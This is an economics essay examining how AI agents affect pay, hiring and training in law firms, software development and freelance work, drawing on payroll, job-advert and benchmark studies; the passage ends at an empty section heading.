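Clients pay for a named lawyer partly because the firm may have to compensate them if its advice is negligent. This liability also limits how many matters a partner can take on. Suppose each matter carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that costs $20 million. A partner responsible for 50 matters a year exposes the firm to an expected loss of $1 million, which rises to $3 million with 150 matters. AI agents that triple the number of matters are therefore worth less than they appear, unless they also reduce errors. Firms already complain about the cost of insurance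 premiums, according to The Law Reporters.

### Small firms

Most lawyers earn far less than equity partners in the Am Law 100. JD Journal (2025), a legal careers site, puts median pay for equity partners at about $1.3 million in firms with more than 600 lawyers, $633,000 in midsize firms and $387,000 in firms with up to 100. The $1.3 million is far below the Am Law 100's average profit per equity partner of $3.59 million, partly because a few very profitable firms raise the average but not the median. Lawyers who practise alone often earn less than $150,000 in family or criminal law, while some in personal injury, tax or intellectual property earn over $400,000.

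A lawyer with no associates has no billings from junior lawyers to lose, so an AI agent that takes over the drafting frees the lawyer's own time. Many of these lawyers charge a fixed price for a will or an uncontested divorce, so they can earn the same fee for fewer hours. But competitors can buy the same tool for a few hundred dollars a month and undercut them.

Personal injury lawyers may be in a better position. They usually charge a share of what the client recovers, often a third, so their fee does not depend on their hours. If a case settles for $300,000, the lawyer receives $100,000, which is $500 an hour if the case takes 200 hours and $833 if AI reduces it to 120. Clients rarely bargain over the percentage, although competition might eventually bring it down. Insurers can use AI too, and if they contest more claims, lawyers will have to spend some of the saved hours responding.

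Small firms that specialise in high-value litigation come closest to the leverage argument's prediction. Lat argues that they can now compete with much larger firms, partly by using AI and other technology to make up for having fewer people. Most of the firms that quickly adopted Milbank's salary scale were in this group, so they can evidently afford to pay associates as much as large firms do. Their success is not all due to AI. They also work with bigger firms when a case needs more lawyers, and companies had started trusting them with important cases before legal agents existed.

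Raghu Ramanathan, who heads the legal business at Thomson Reuters, expects some firms to become small, partner-heavy practices that sell highly specialised advice, while others build their pricing around technology. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the second group.

### Lawyers who work for one company

In-house lawyers work for a single company and earn a salary, usually with a bonus and sometimes shares. The median legal chief in a survey of mostly public companies earns $1.2 million, less than most equity partners at the leading law firms can earn, according to Bloomberg Government's *Geopolitical, Tech Risks Fuel Rising Legal Chief Compensation* (2026). Company size is the best predictor of their pay, as it is for chief executives.

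AI lets in-house lawyers do work that they used to send to law firms, but the company receives most of the benefit. If a legal chief uses AI agents to cut a $20 million annual bill for outside lawyers by a quarter, the company saves $5 million a year, more than four times the legal chief's pay. Partners at a law firm would divide an extra $5 million of profit among themselves, but the legal chief gains only if the company pays a bonus or the result helps them get a better job.

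Law360 Pulse's *AI Skills Attracting Higher In-House Atty Salaries* reports a forecast that in-house salaries will rise more slowly in 2027, with the highest pay going to people with special skills such as AI expertise. This suggests that companies aren't moving a great deal of work in-house, since they would probably be competing harder for lawyers if they were. But a legal department with good agents might take on more work without hiring anyone. A fall in companies' spending on outside lawyers would be clearer evidence of a move in-house, and the revenue of large firms gives no sign of such a fall yet.

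## Is automation holding down pay for routine professional work?

American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, but there is little sign that they have cut the pay of people already in those jobs. Advertised pay for such jobs has risen faster than elsewhere, largely because fewer of the openings are for beginners. Skilled freelancers seem to have fared worse, since clients can choose someone cheaper for every new contract.

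### How automation can lower pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of automation on wages. A machine that takes over a task reduces the demand for people to do it, which they call the displacement effect. Automation also makes the finished product cheaper, and if customers buy more of it, employers need more people for the remaining tasks.

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can therefore lower pay more than one that is much cheaper. Suppose a contract costs a client $1,000, half for document review and half for advice, and AI takes over the review. If the AI costs $450 a contract, the price falls to $950. With an elasticity of demand of 1, clients buy about 5% more contracts, and lawyers earn $526 for every $1,000 they earned before. If the AI costs only $50, the price falls to $550, clients buy 82% more contracts, and lawyers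 earn $909.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo add that some employers pay people more than they could earn elsewhere with the same skills. These employers save the most by automating, so automation tends to remove these better-paid jobs. Suppose a law graduate could earn $235,000 at a large firm or $120,000 at a small one. If the large firm uses agents instead of hiring the graduate, who then joins the small firm, the graduate earns $115,000 a year less, although neither firm has changed its pay.

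Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016, and that about a fifth of that half came from lost wage premiums. Those figures cover older machines and software, which mostly replaced factory and clerical workers.

### Losing easy work or expert work

Automation can raise or lower the pay of people who keep their jobs, depending on which tasks it removes. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that required training. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job, which left work that more people could do, so their pay fell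 and employment rose.

The same AI tool can have both effects within one profession. Software that reviews documents automates an easy part of the job for a lawyer who also negotiates deals, but the most expert part for someone hired only to review documents.

The accounting firm PwC divides whole occupations in a similar way in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which draws on more than a billion job adverts from six continents. It calls a job "professionalised" if AI complements its expertise and "democratised" if AI makes it easier to enter. PwC uses lawyers to illustrate the first group and puts software developers in the second. The developers' classification makes some sense because needing to know how to code used to keep most people out of the occupation, but deciding what to build and whether it is safe to release still takes expertise.

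Employment has grown twice as fast in professionalised jobs as in democratised ones, and wages have grown much faster, according to a summary in Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). Autor and Thompson's theory predicts the faster wage growth but not the faster job growth, because fewer people should be able to do a job that demands more expertise. Demand for professionalised work may have grown faster for other reasons.

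### Fewer young recruits, on similar salaries

The best evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees of ADP's clients each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It keeps the set of firms fixed and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how much of the work AI could do.

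From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed jobs therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

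Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones.

The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. Collaborative use is not associated with slower growth for young workers, and is associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

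These employment figures fit the model of Ide and Talamàs, in which AI agents with a junior's knowledge compete with people who do routine work and increase the demand for experts. But in the model, pay for routine work also falls, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay growth between jobs more and less exposed to AI, in any age group.

If firms had stopped hiring low-paid beginners, average pay might not reveal a pay cut, so the economists looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay adjusted for inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, for both younger and older workers. Among new recruits, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure for the young and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older people. All these differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

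Salaries may just be slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut them, and a law firm with a fixed salary scale may find it easier to cut its intake from 20 associates to 10 than to offer each of them less. The effects that Autor and Thompson describe may also be cancelling out, if AI has taken over easy tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others.

Raises may also have slowed because employees have fewer outside offers. Ahn and Carollo (2026) use American household and employer surveys to follow people between jobs. Since language models arrived, the rates at which workers find jobs and switch employers have fallen more in the occupations with the most AI exposure and adoption than in others. The positive link between AI and wage growth has also weakened markedly.

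The payroll study provides little evidence about the people at the top of either profession, because it measures base pay, which leaves out bonuses, shares and partners' profits. It also provides little evidence about junior lawyers, because the economists list lawyers among the jobs that people can do from home but that have relatively low exposure to AI.

For a time after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the gap later shrank. This may reflect a change in which junior engineers were employed rather than better pay for comparable engineers.

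Comparing pay within a job also leaves out people who never got that job. If a graduate who would have earned $90,000 as a junior developer takes a job at $60,000 instead, nobody's salary has fallen, but the graduate earns a third less than they would have. This is the kind of lost premium that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

### How average pay can rise without a raise

Data from job adverts are more encouraging. In September 2026, the job site Indeed published an analysis of American adverts that included a salary. Advertised pay had risen by about 46% since 2021 in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software development, compared with 25% in the least exposed third. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), an article by a company that sells interview coaching, describes the results in detail.

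Over the same period, the entry-level share of adverts in the most exposed occupations fell from 29% to 10%, and the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. This would have raised average pay even if no job had paid a dollar more. Suppose entry-level jobs always pay $60,000, mid-level jobs $90,000 and senior jobs $130,000:

| Level | Salary in both years | Share of adverts in 2021 | Share of adverts in 2026 |
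|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $60,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $90,000 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | $130,000 | 22% | 47% |
| Average advertised salary | | $90,100 | $105,800 |

The composition effect alone raises the average by 17%. That is about equal to the whole gap between the two groups of occupations, since pay that rises by 46% ends up 17% ahead of pay that rises by 25%. However, the salaries in this example are invented, and the least exposed occupations also shifted towards senior jobs, by about a third as much.

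Indeed's own calculations lead to a similar conclusion. Its economists estimated how much faster advertised pay had grown in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, in three separate ways:

| What the estimate holds constant | Extra growth in advertised pay |
|---|---|
| The mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| The job title | 4.7% |
| The mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4%, which could be due to chance |

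Indeed warns that the last estimate may be too low, because if AI is the reason employers now want more senior people, holding seniority constant removes part of AI's effect. That is a fair point about the average advert, but the 2.4% is still the relevant figure for an engineer who wants to know whether AI has raised pay for work at their own level.

If the leverage argument is right, senior pay should rise faster than junior pay. Measured from 2021, the pay lead of exposed occupations is large for senior jobs, moderate for mid-level jobs and only about 2 percentage points for entry-level jobs. But measured from 2022, just before ChatGPT could have had much effect, the lead is far more even across levels and is about 5 points for entry-level jobs. So some of the senior advantage seems to predate ChatGPT. Most of the differences between levels are not statistically significant.

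Entry-level adverts have become rare in software development. They made up 4.5% of the field's adverts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 91.3% in personal care and home health, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). An advert for a "software developer" is therefore usually for an experienced person, and the salary it lists is higher than a graduate's typical starting pay.

### Have wages fallen in the most exposed occupations?

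Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, reach a gloomier conclusion from official data. They use difference-in-differences to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They count an occupation as highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 qualify. They report that inflation-adjusted wages in these occupations fell 6.7% relative to the rest after 2022, with no clear effect on employment. They call this wage compression, meaning slower pay growth in affected work.

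The regression measures the level of wages by comparing average pay in 2023 to 2025 with average pay in 2015 to 2022. The result therefore means that pay in exposed occupations was about 6.7% lower than expected in the later period, not that it falls a further 6.7% behind each year. If their pay was already slipping in 2019, the estimated effect of AI would include some of that decline.

Even as a difference in levels, 6.7% is probably too high. The report gives an estimate for blue-collar workers, although none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar. A comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs could not produce that estimate, so the calculation probably used each occupation's score, from 0 to 1. If so, 6.7% is the difference between using AI for none of an occupation's tasks and using it for all of them. The 11 occupations average about 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the gap between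 the two groups would be roughly 3%.

Other figures in the report also point to a smaller gap. When Edlich and Slok lower the exposure cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, they find wages 1.9% lower. With a cutoff of 0.6, they find wages 1.7% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If AI were holding down wages, the strictest cutoff should give the largest effect. From 2022 to 2024, average inflation-adjusted pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% in the others, counting each occupation equally.

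Edlich and Slok also find that low-paid workers suffer most, with a fall of 10.7% in the bottom quarter of occupations by wage and no significant effect in the top quarter. These quarters group whole occupations, so the results do not compare junior and senior professionals. A first-year associate and a senior partner fall in the same quarter because both count as lawyers. The top quarter's result also does not rule out harm to its workers. The estimate is a fall of 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%.

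The report's appendix is more useful for law and software, because it lists each occupation separately:

| Occupation | Share of tasks with observed AI use | Change in employment, 2022 to 2024 | Change in inflation-adjusted pay, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 17% | +5.7% | +4.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 29% | +6.4% | −1.4% |
| Software developers | 29% | +7.8% | +1.3% |
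| Software testers | 52% | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Web developers | 48% | −11.0% | +5.1% |
| Computer programmers | 75% | −17.2% | −6.1% |

Neither lawyers nor software developers are near the cutoff, so the headline result does not apply to them. Some of the differences fit the idea that AI lowers pay for routine work. Pay fell for programmers relative to software developers, and for paralegals relative to lawyers. In the official classification, programmers mainly write code to other people's designs, while software developers do more of the designing. The figures also fit PwC's view that AI has been better for lawyers than for developers.

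Autor and Thompson's theory does not explain why programmers' pay and employment both fell. A fall in demand for programmers would explain this better, and so might employers retitling their better-paid programmers as developers. Web developers fit the theory, because their employment fell and their pay rose, although the figures would look the same if firms had dismissed their lowest-paid web developers.

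All these wage figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that pools several years of responses. The Bureau says this limits the survey's use for tracking change. It also adopted a new estimation method in 2021 and changed how it estimates wages again in 2022, just before the period in which Edlich and Slok look for an effect. California's employment department discourages comparisons over time altogether in *OEWS Wages*, its guide to the data.

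Vanguard, another investment firm, reported the opposite. Wages and jobs had both grown faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Human Progress' *AI Is Creating More Work, Countering the Doomers for Now*. Vanguard defined exposure by the tasks AI could assist with or replace, while Apollo used records of what people had asked Claude to do. Measures of what AI could do tend to include many well-paid professionals, while Apollo's 11 occupations include data entry keyers and customer service representatives.

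### Freelancers compete more on price

A salaried job usually combines many tasks, and its pay changes slowly. Freelance contracts are shorter and often cover a single task, so the effects of AI should appear there sooner, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 freelancers completed from January 2021 to March 2026 on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects. For each quarter, the researchers used each freelancer's profile to predict how many contracts they would win. They then worked out how much of the prediction came from signs of skill, such as education, experience and past ratings, and how much from the freelancer's hourly rate.

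After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of skill fell by about 7.8% in translation, the most exposed kind of work, relative to work with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. By the last year of the study, the fall had grown to 10.1% and the rise to 1.8%.

The contribution of skill fell partly because the number of contracts fell, by about 7% in the most exposed work. The contributions must add up to the predicted number of contracts, so their total had to shrink too. The change in the contribution of price is more informative, because it rose even as the total fell.

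Clients could also have started treating a high price as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked who got the work. Freelancers with strong profiles used to win many more contracts than those with weak ones. In the most exposed work, that advantage shrank by about 6% after ChatGPT's release, and by about 10% in the last year. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers. That shift was not statistically significant over the whole period, but it was in the last year, when it reached about 8%.

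Siddiq and Zhang call this the commoditisation of labour. If clients expect AI to bring everyone's work up to a similar standard, they have less reason to pay for the best person. This resembles the early experiments in which AI assistants helped weaker performers most, except that here strong performers lose business as a result.

The study counts contracts rather than dollars, so it does not show that skilled freelancers earn less. A good programmer who used agents to take on two large projects instead of ten small ones would appear to be in less demand. The data also include only one snapshot of most profile details and hourly rates, from March 2026, and omit freelancers who had closed their accounts.

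Earlier research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both contracts and income after the AI tools appeared. Top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse, according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026). A reputation for good writing seems to have offered little protection once clients could get acceptable writing almost free.

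Skill helped more where AI complements the work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell, especially for short jobs. In fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. That split is much closer to what the leverage argument predicts.

Success in one field can also attract competitors from another. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that freelancers moved into programming after ChatGPT's release, and that highly skilled ones were the most likely to do so. If AI lets a good translator or designer learn to code, established programmers will face more competition, even though they can use AI too.

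Top freelancers lack the protection that liability and loyal clients give law partners. They usually sell finished work, which the client can compare with what an AI produces. Legal work that clients can buy in separate pieces is therefore more likely to become a commodity. Legal translation, for instance, has one of the highest exposure scores on Upwork.

### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic boom

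Young professionals might be struggling for reasons that have little to do with AI. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make employers less willing to expand. Companies also hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back. Researchers at the New York Fed link graduates' difficulties more closely to remote work, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people.

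Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in the most exposed jobs after they adjusted for each factor:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
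| How common remote work is | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three factors | 8.0, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Rising rates hit construction hard, for example, but construction has low exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

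Remote work explains a little more. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as payroll data allowed, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new recruits. Exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, also show weaker growth for young workers.

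Adjusting for education changes the gap most, but the change is hard to interpret. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared. If so, the smaller gap of 9.1 points is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the most exposed jobs mostly require degrees and the least exposed jobs mostly do not.

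A change in American tax law also made software development more expensive from 2022, because companies could no longer deduct its full cost at once. This may have reduced hiring of junior engineers, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. The gap is nearly as large when the economists exclude technology firms, and almost unchanged when they exclude computer occupations.

The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and its peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* also finds that adverts for exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release, although advertised pay in those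 jobs has risen faster than in others.

Hiring has weakened in similar jobs in Britain, where online vacancies have shrunk more in more exposed occupations, according to Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026). Britain also had a pandemic boom and rising interest rates, so this helps confirm the pattern but not its cause. In the New York Fed's district, significantly more employers say they are retraining workers in exposed occupations than say they are hiring fewer, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026).

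A general hiring slowdown would also hurt young people most, because they need someone to hire them while older workers can stay in their current jobs. But a slowdown is a harder way to explain the link with automation, since the harm to young people should not then depend on whether workers in an occupation hand their tasks to AI or work through them with it.

The biggest doubt is about the size of the decline. ADP's clients include few very small firms, so its payroll data may miss some hiring by start-ups that use AI, although these seem to prefer senior staff. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for the youngest workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. The survey has not yet covered 2025 and 2026, when coding agents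 came into wide use and the gap in the payroll data kept growing.

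## How long could today's experts keep their advantage?

AI agents can do more and more of the experts' own work, which could end the experts' advantage within years. Firms are also hiring fewer beginners, which would eventually make experienced people scarcer and raise their pay. But agents are improving much faster than reduced hiring can shrink a profession, so the shortage may come too late to help today's experts.

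### How much judgement can agents already exercise?

METR, which ran the trials with experienced programmers, also measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

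The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

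AI agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

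Results from inside AI companies are also less impressive than the 27 hours suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and its ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A horizon at 80% is always shorter than one at 50%, but Naam finds a large gap even when he compares horizons at the same success rate.

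The 80% figure may matter more for experts, because if an agent completes only half of its long tasks, someone still has to check which ones it got right. Employers evidently think some people's judgement justifies heavy spending on computing, since Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Legal agents have a similar weakness. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a set of documents into a finished piece of legal work. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which covers 120 private tasks, the best model met 96.3% of the criteria but met all of them on only 27% of tasks. It took about half an hour and $11 per task. Two AI models graded the work, and there is no score for human lawyers, whose drafts also have faults.

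*Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that Harvey's full benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 criteria per task. If the private tasks are similar, the best agent misses about two criteria in each task, and a lawyer has to find them.

That lawyer's advantage could disappear quite suddenly. If each task had 60 criteria and an agent's chance of meeting each one were independent of the others, the agent would need to meet 99.8% of the criteria to complete 90% of tasks perfectly. A rise of only 3.5 percentage points, from 96.3% to 99.8%, would turn a draft that always needs careful review into one that rarely does.

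Legal research questions usually have an answer that can be found. In an earlier study by the same company, AI tools had already matched or beaten lawyers' accuracy on this kind of work, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*.

### What happened to mathematicians

Mathematics shows how quickly an expert's lead can shrink. The blog Computational Complexity (February 2026) likened AI to an early-career graduate student. It quoted the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who said he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. By that autumn, AI systems had solved several of the field's most famous open problems.

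Mathematicians' views of AI seem to depend on how established they are. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (September 2026), Baker calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin fears that early-career mathematicians will leave in large numbers within five years. These are only two opinions, and neither concerns pay. A professor's salary depends little on how many theorems they prove in a year, so mathematics is better evidence about who will get a job than about what the best will earn.

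The Washington University in St. Louis paper *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to their purpose. Universities could cut posts even if society needed, more than ever, people who insist on proof and reject claims that merely sound right. Similarly, clients might still need excellent legal advice but buy it from fewer lawyers.

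Mathematics may also have changed first because a computer can check a proof. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. No program can check whether a merger agreement will protect a client in a dispute five years later. Software falls in between, because an engineer can test code immediately but may not discover a bad design until the system has grown. If so, agents should catch up with top engineers sooner than with top corporate lawyers.

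### Being right and being trusted

An agent that judged as well as a partner would not automatically replace the partner, because clients may still want a person to answer for the result. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, tells students that they have to check any AI output they use in a paper themselves. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can now do the work of a research intern, but that people still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. It hopes to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

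Authority like this protects a person's job better than it protects their pay. Suppose agents make a $20 million mistake in one legal matter out of a thousand. The expected loss is $20,000 a matter, and a client might pay a lawyer a little more than that to take on the risk. Any licensed lawyer with enough insurance could take it on. A star partner could charge more only by making the mistake less likely. A review that halved the risk would be worth another $10,000 a matter, but the star could not charge that extra amount if agents no longer made mistakes that the star could catch.

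Clients may keep paying for a famous name after that point, because they cannot easily tell how good the agents are. Insurers could eventually shorten the delay, because an insurer with records of 100,000 contracts reviewed by agents would know the agents' error rate far more precisely than anyone knows a single partner's.

Engineers have less of this protection. They don't need a licence, and their employer usually bears the loss when software fails. A company that lets only senior engineers approve risky changes can drop that rule whenever it trusts its AI agents enough.

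Supervision also loses its purpose if the supervisor knows less than the AI agent. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Luis Garicano*, Garicano says people have to be smarter than an AI to correct it. He expects a sudden jump in AI's effects once it no longer needs a person to catch its mistakes, because until then the person's time limits how much the AI can do.

### When does training a junior stop paying?

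Juniors in law and finance pay for much of their training from seniors by doing routine work for less than it is worth. They have little money to pay upfront, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this arrangement when AI can do the routine work.

A simplified version shows how the bargain works. A junior can leave at any time and earn what their knowledge is worth elsewhere, so the senior passes it on gradually to give the junior a reason to stay. If people discount future income at a rate r and the junior works unpaid, the junior's output can grow at that same rate. Training that begins when the junior produces x a year and ends when they produce X then lasts

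T = ln(X / x) / r

years, and the junior's work is worth x × T to the senior in today's money. If the senior teaches very little at the start, the junior produces little for a long time. If the senior teaches a lot, the junior is soon ready to leave. The senior does best when X is e times x, where e is Euler's number, about 2.72. With a discount rate of 10%, training then takes ten years.

AI sets a minimum for x, because nobody needs a junior who knows less than a nearly free agent. Garicano and Rayo define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. When this ratio is above e, the senior can keep to the ideal plan, and training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. The table applies the simplified formula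 with a discount rate of 10%:

| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Output of a trained expert | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | 10 | 368 |
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 733 |

If recruiting and teaching a junior costs the senior 200, the senior stops training juniors in the fourth row. In the last row, AI has also doubled what an expert can produce, and training pays better than in any earlier row. The ratio there is still below e, so although training is safe above e, it can also survive below it.

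In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a floor and a ceiling. In his law-firm example, associates skip the menial work, start on harder tasks and finish their training sooner, so partners have fewer years to profit from them. If AI also makes a fully trained associate much more productive, the firm may still want to hire. Rayo suggests a firm could estimate its own ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone.

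The people who never get trained are the first to lose out. Rayo warns that if this happened across the economy, human knowledge would start to disappear, and society would be left with whatever AI could do by itself.

### Learning from weaker experts

Knowledge can also spread more slowly when every junior still finds a job. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models people who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice who works beside an expert becomes as skilled as that expert. Each expert who takes on work needs several novices, so the best experts train all the novices.

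Imagine 100 experts and 100 novices. If each expert needs four novices, the best 25 experts teach the whole next generation. If AI does half of the novices' work, each expert needs only two, and the best 50 do the teaching. Every novice still has a job, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th.

Ide assumes that a few people are far more skilled than the rest. A Pareto distribution, a standard way to describe very unequal incomes, can represent this. If its exponent is 3, average skill rises by 59% a generation when each expert trains four novices (4^(1/3) = 1.59) and by 26% when each trains two, so the difference grows with each generation.

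Output rises at first because machines do routine tasks better than novices and free those novices to help more experts produce. Today's best experts gain. Some novices lose because they get a weaker teacher, and so do the people they later train. Novices would pay to keep working with a top expert, but they can't borrow the money because lenders can't seize skills as collateral. The best experts already pay novices as little as they can, so novices can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable.

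Ide also describes how AI could speed up learning. If it saved experts enough supervision time to run more projects, each might train more novices. He thinks the early evidence fits the gloomier case better, and cites anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. His main model assumes that every routine task teaches a novice equally well. But a junior who spends the night renaming files probably learns little, so AI could take over that kind of work without much harm.

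### Why each firm would rather hire than train

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that workers can take elsewhere. Firms used to solve this problem by making money from juniors' work while they learned. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm could bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts, which covered the associate's salary and training costs.

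Suppose an associate costs a firm $400,000 a year and used to bring in $500,000. With AI doing the contract review, the associate brings in only $200,000, and the firm loses $600,000 over three years of training. By then the associate is worth $300,000 a year more than their pay. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer a raise of almost that much, and the first firm has to match it or lose the associate. Either way, it can't recover its $600,000. Each firm does better by hiring associates that others have trained, but if they all do this, there will soon be no newly trained associates to hire.

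Good teaching makes the problem worse. Ide describes Emanuel and colleagues' study of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced coworkers got more feedback and later wrote better code, but other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

Some software employers have stopped training. According to Silicon Continent, one technology executive told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his company no longer hired anyone below a mid-level engineer, a rank that usually takes three to seven years to reach. At a start-up, a single data scientist did work that had needed 75 people at an executive's previous company. These are anecdotes, but they fit the fall in junior hiring in the payroll data. Large law firms have been more cautious and still recruit new graduates, but they also compete hard for experienced lawyers.

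Garicano and Rayo's proposed remedies mostly change who pays for training. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, though a firm would struggle to enforce this if a rival offered more. Governments could pay part of the cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages during certified training. Universities could also try to train students to outperform AI before they start work, but this gets harder as AI improves.

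### Three paths for top pay

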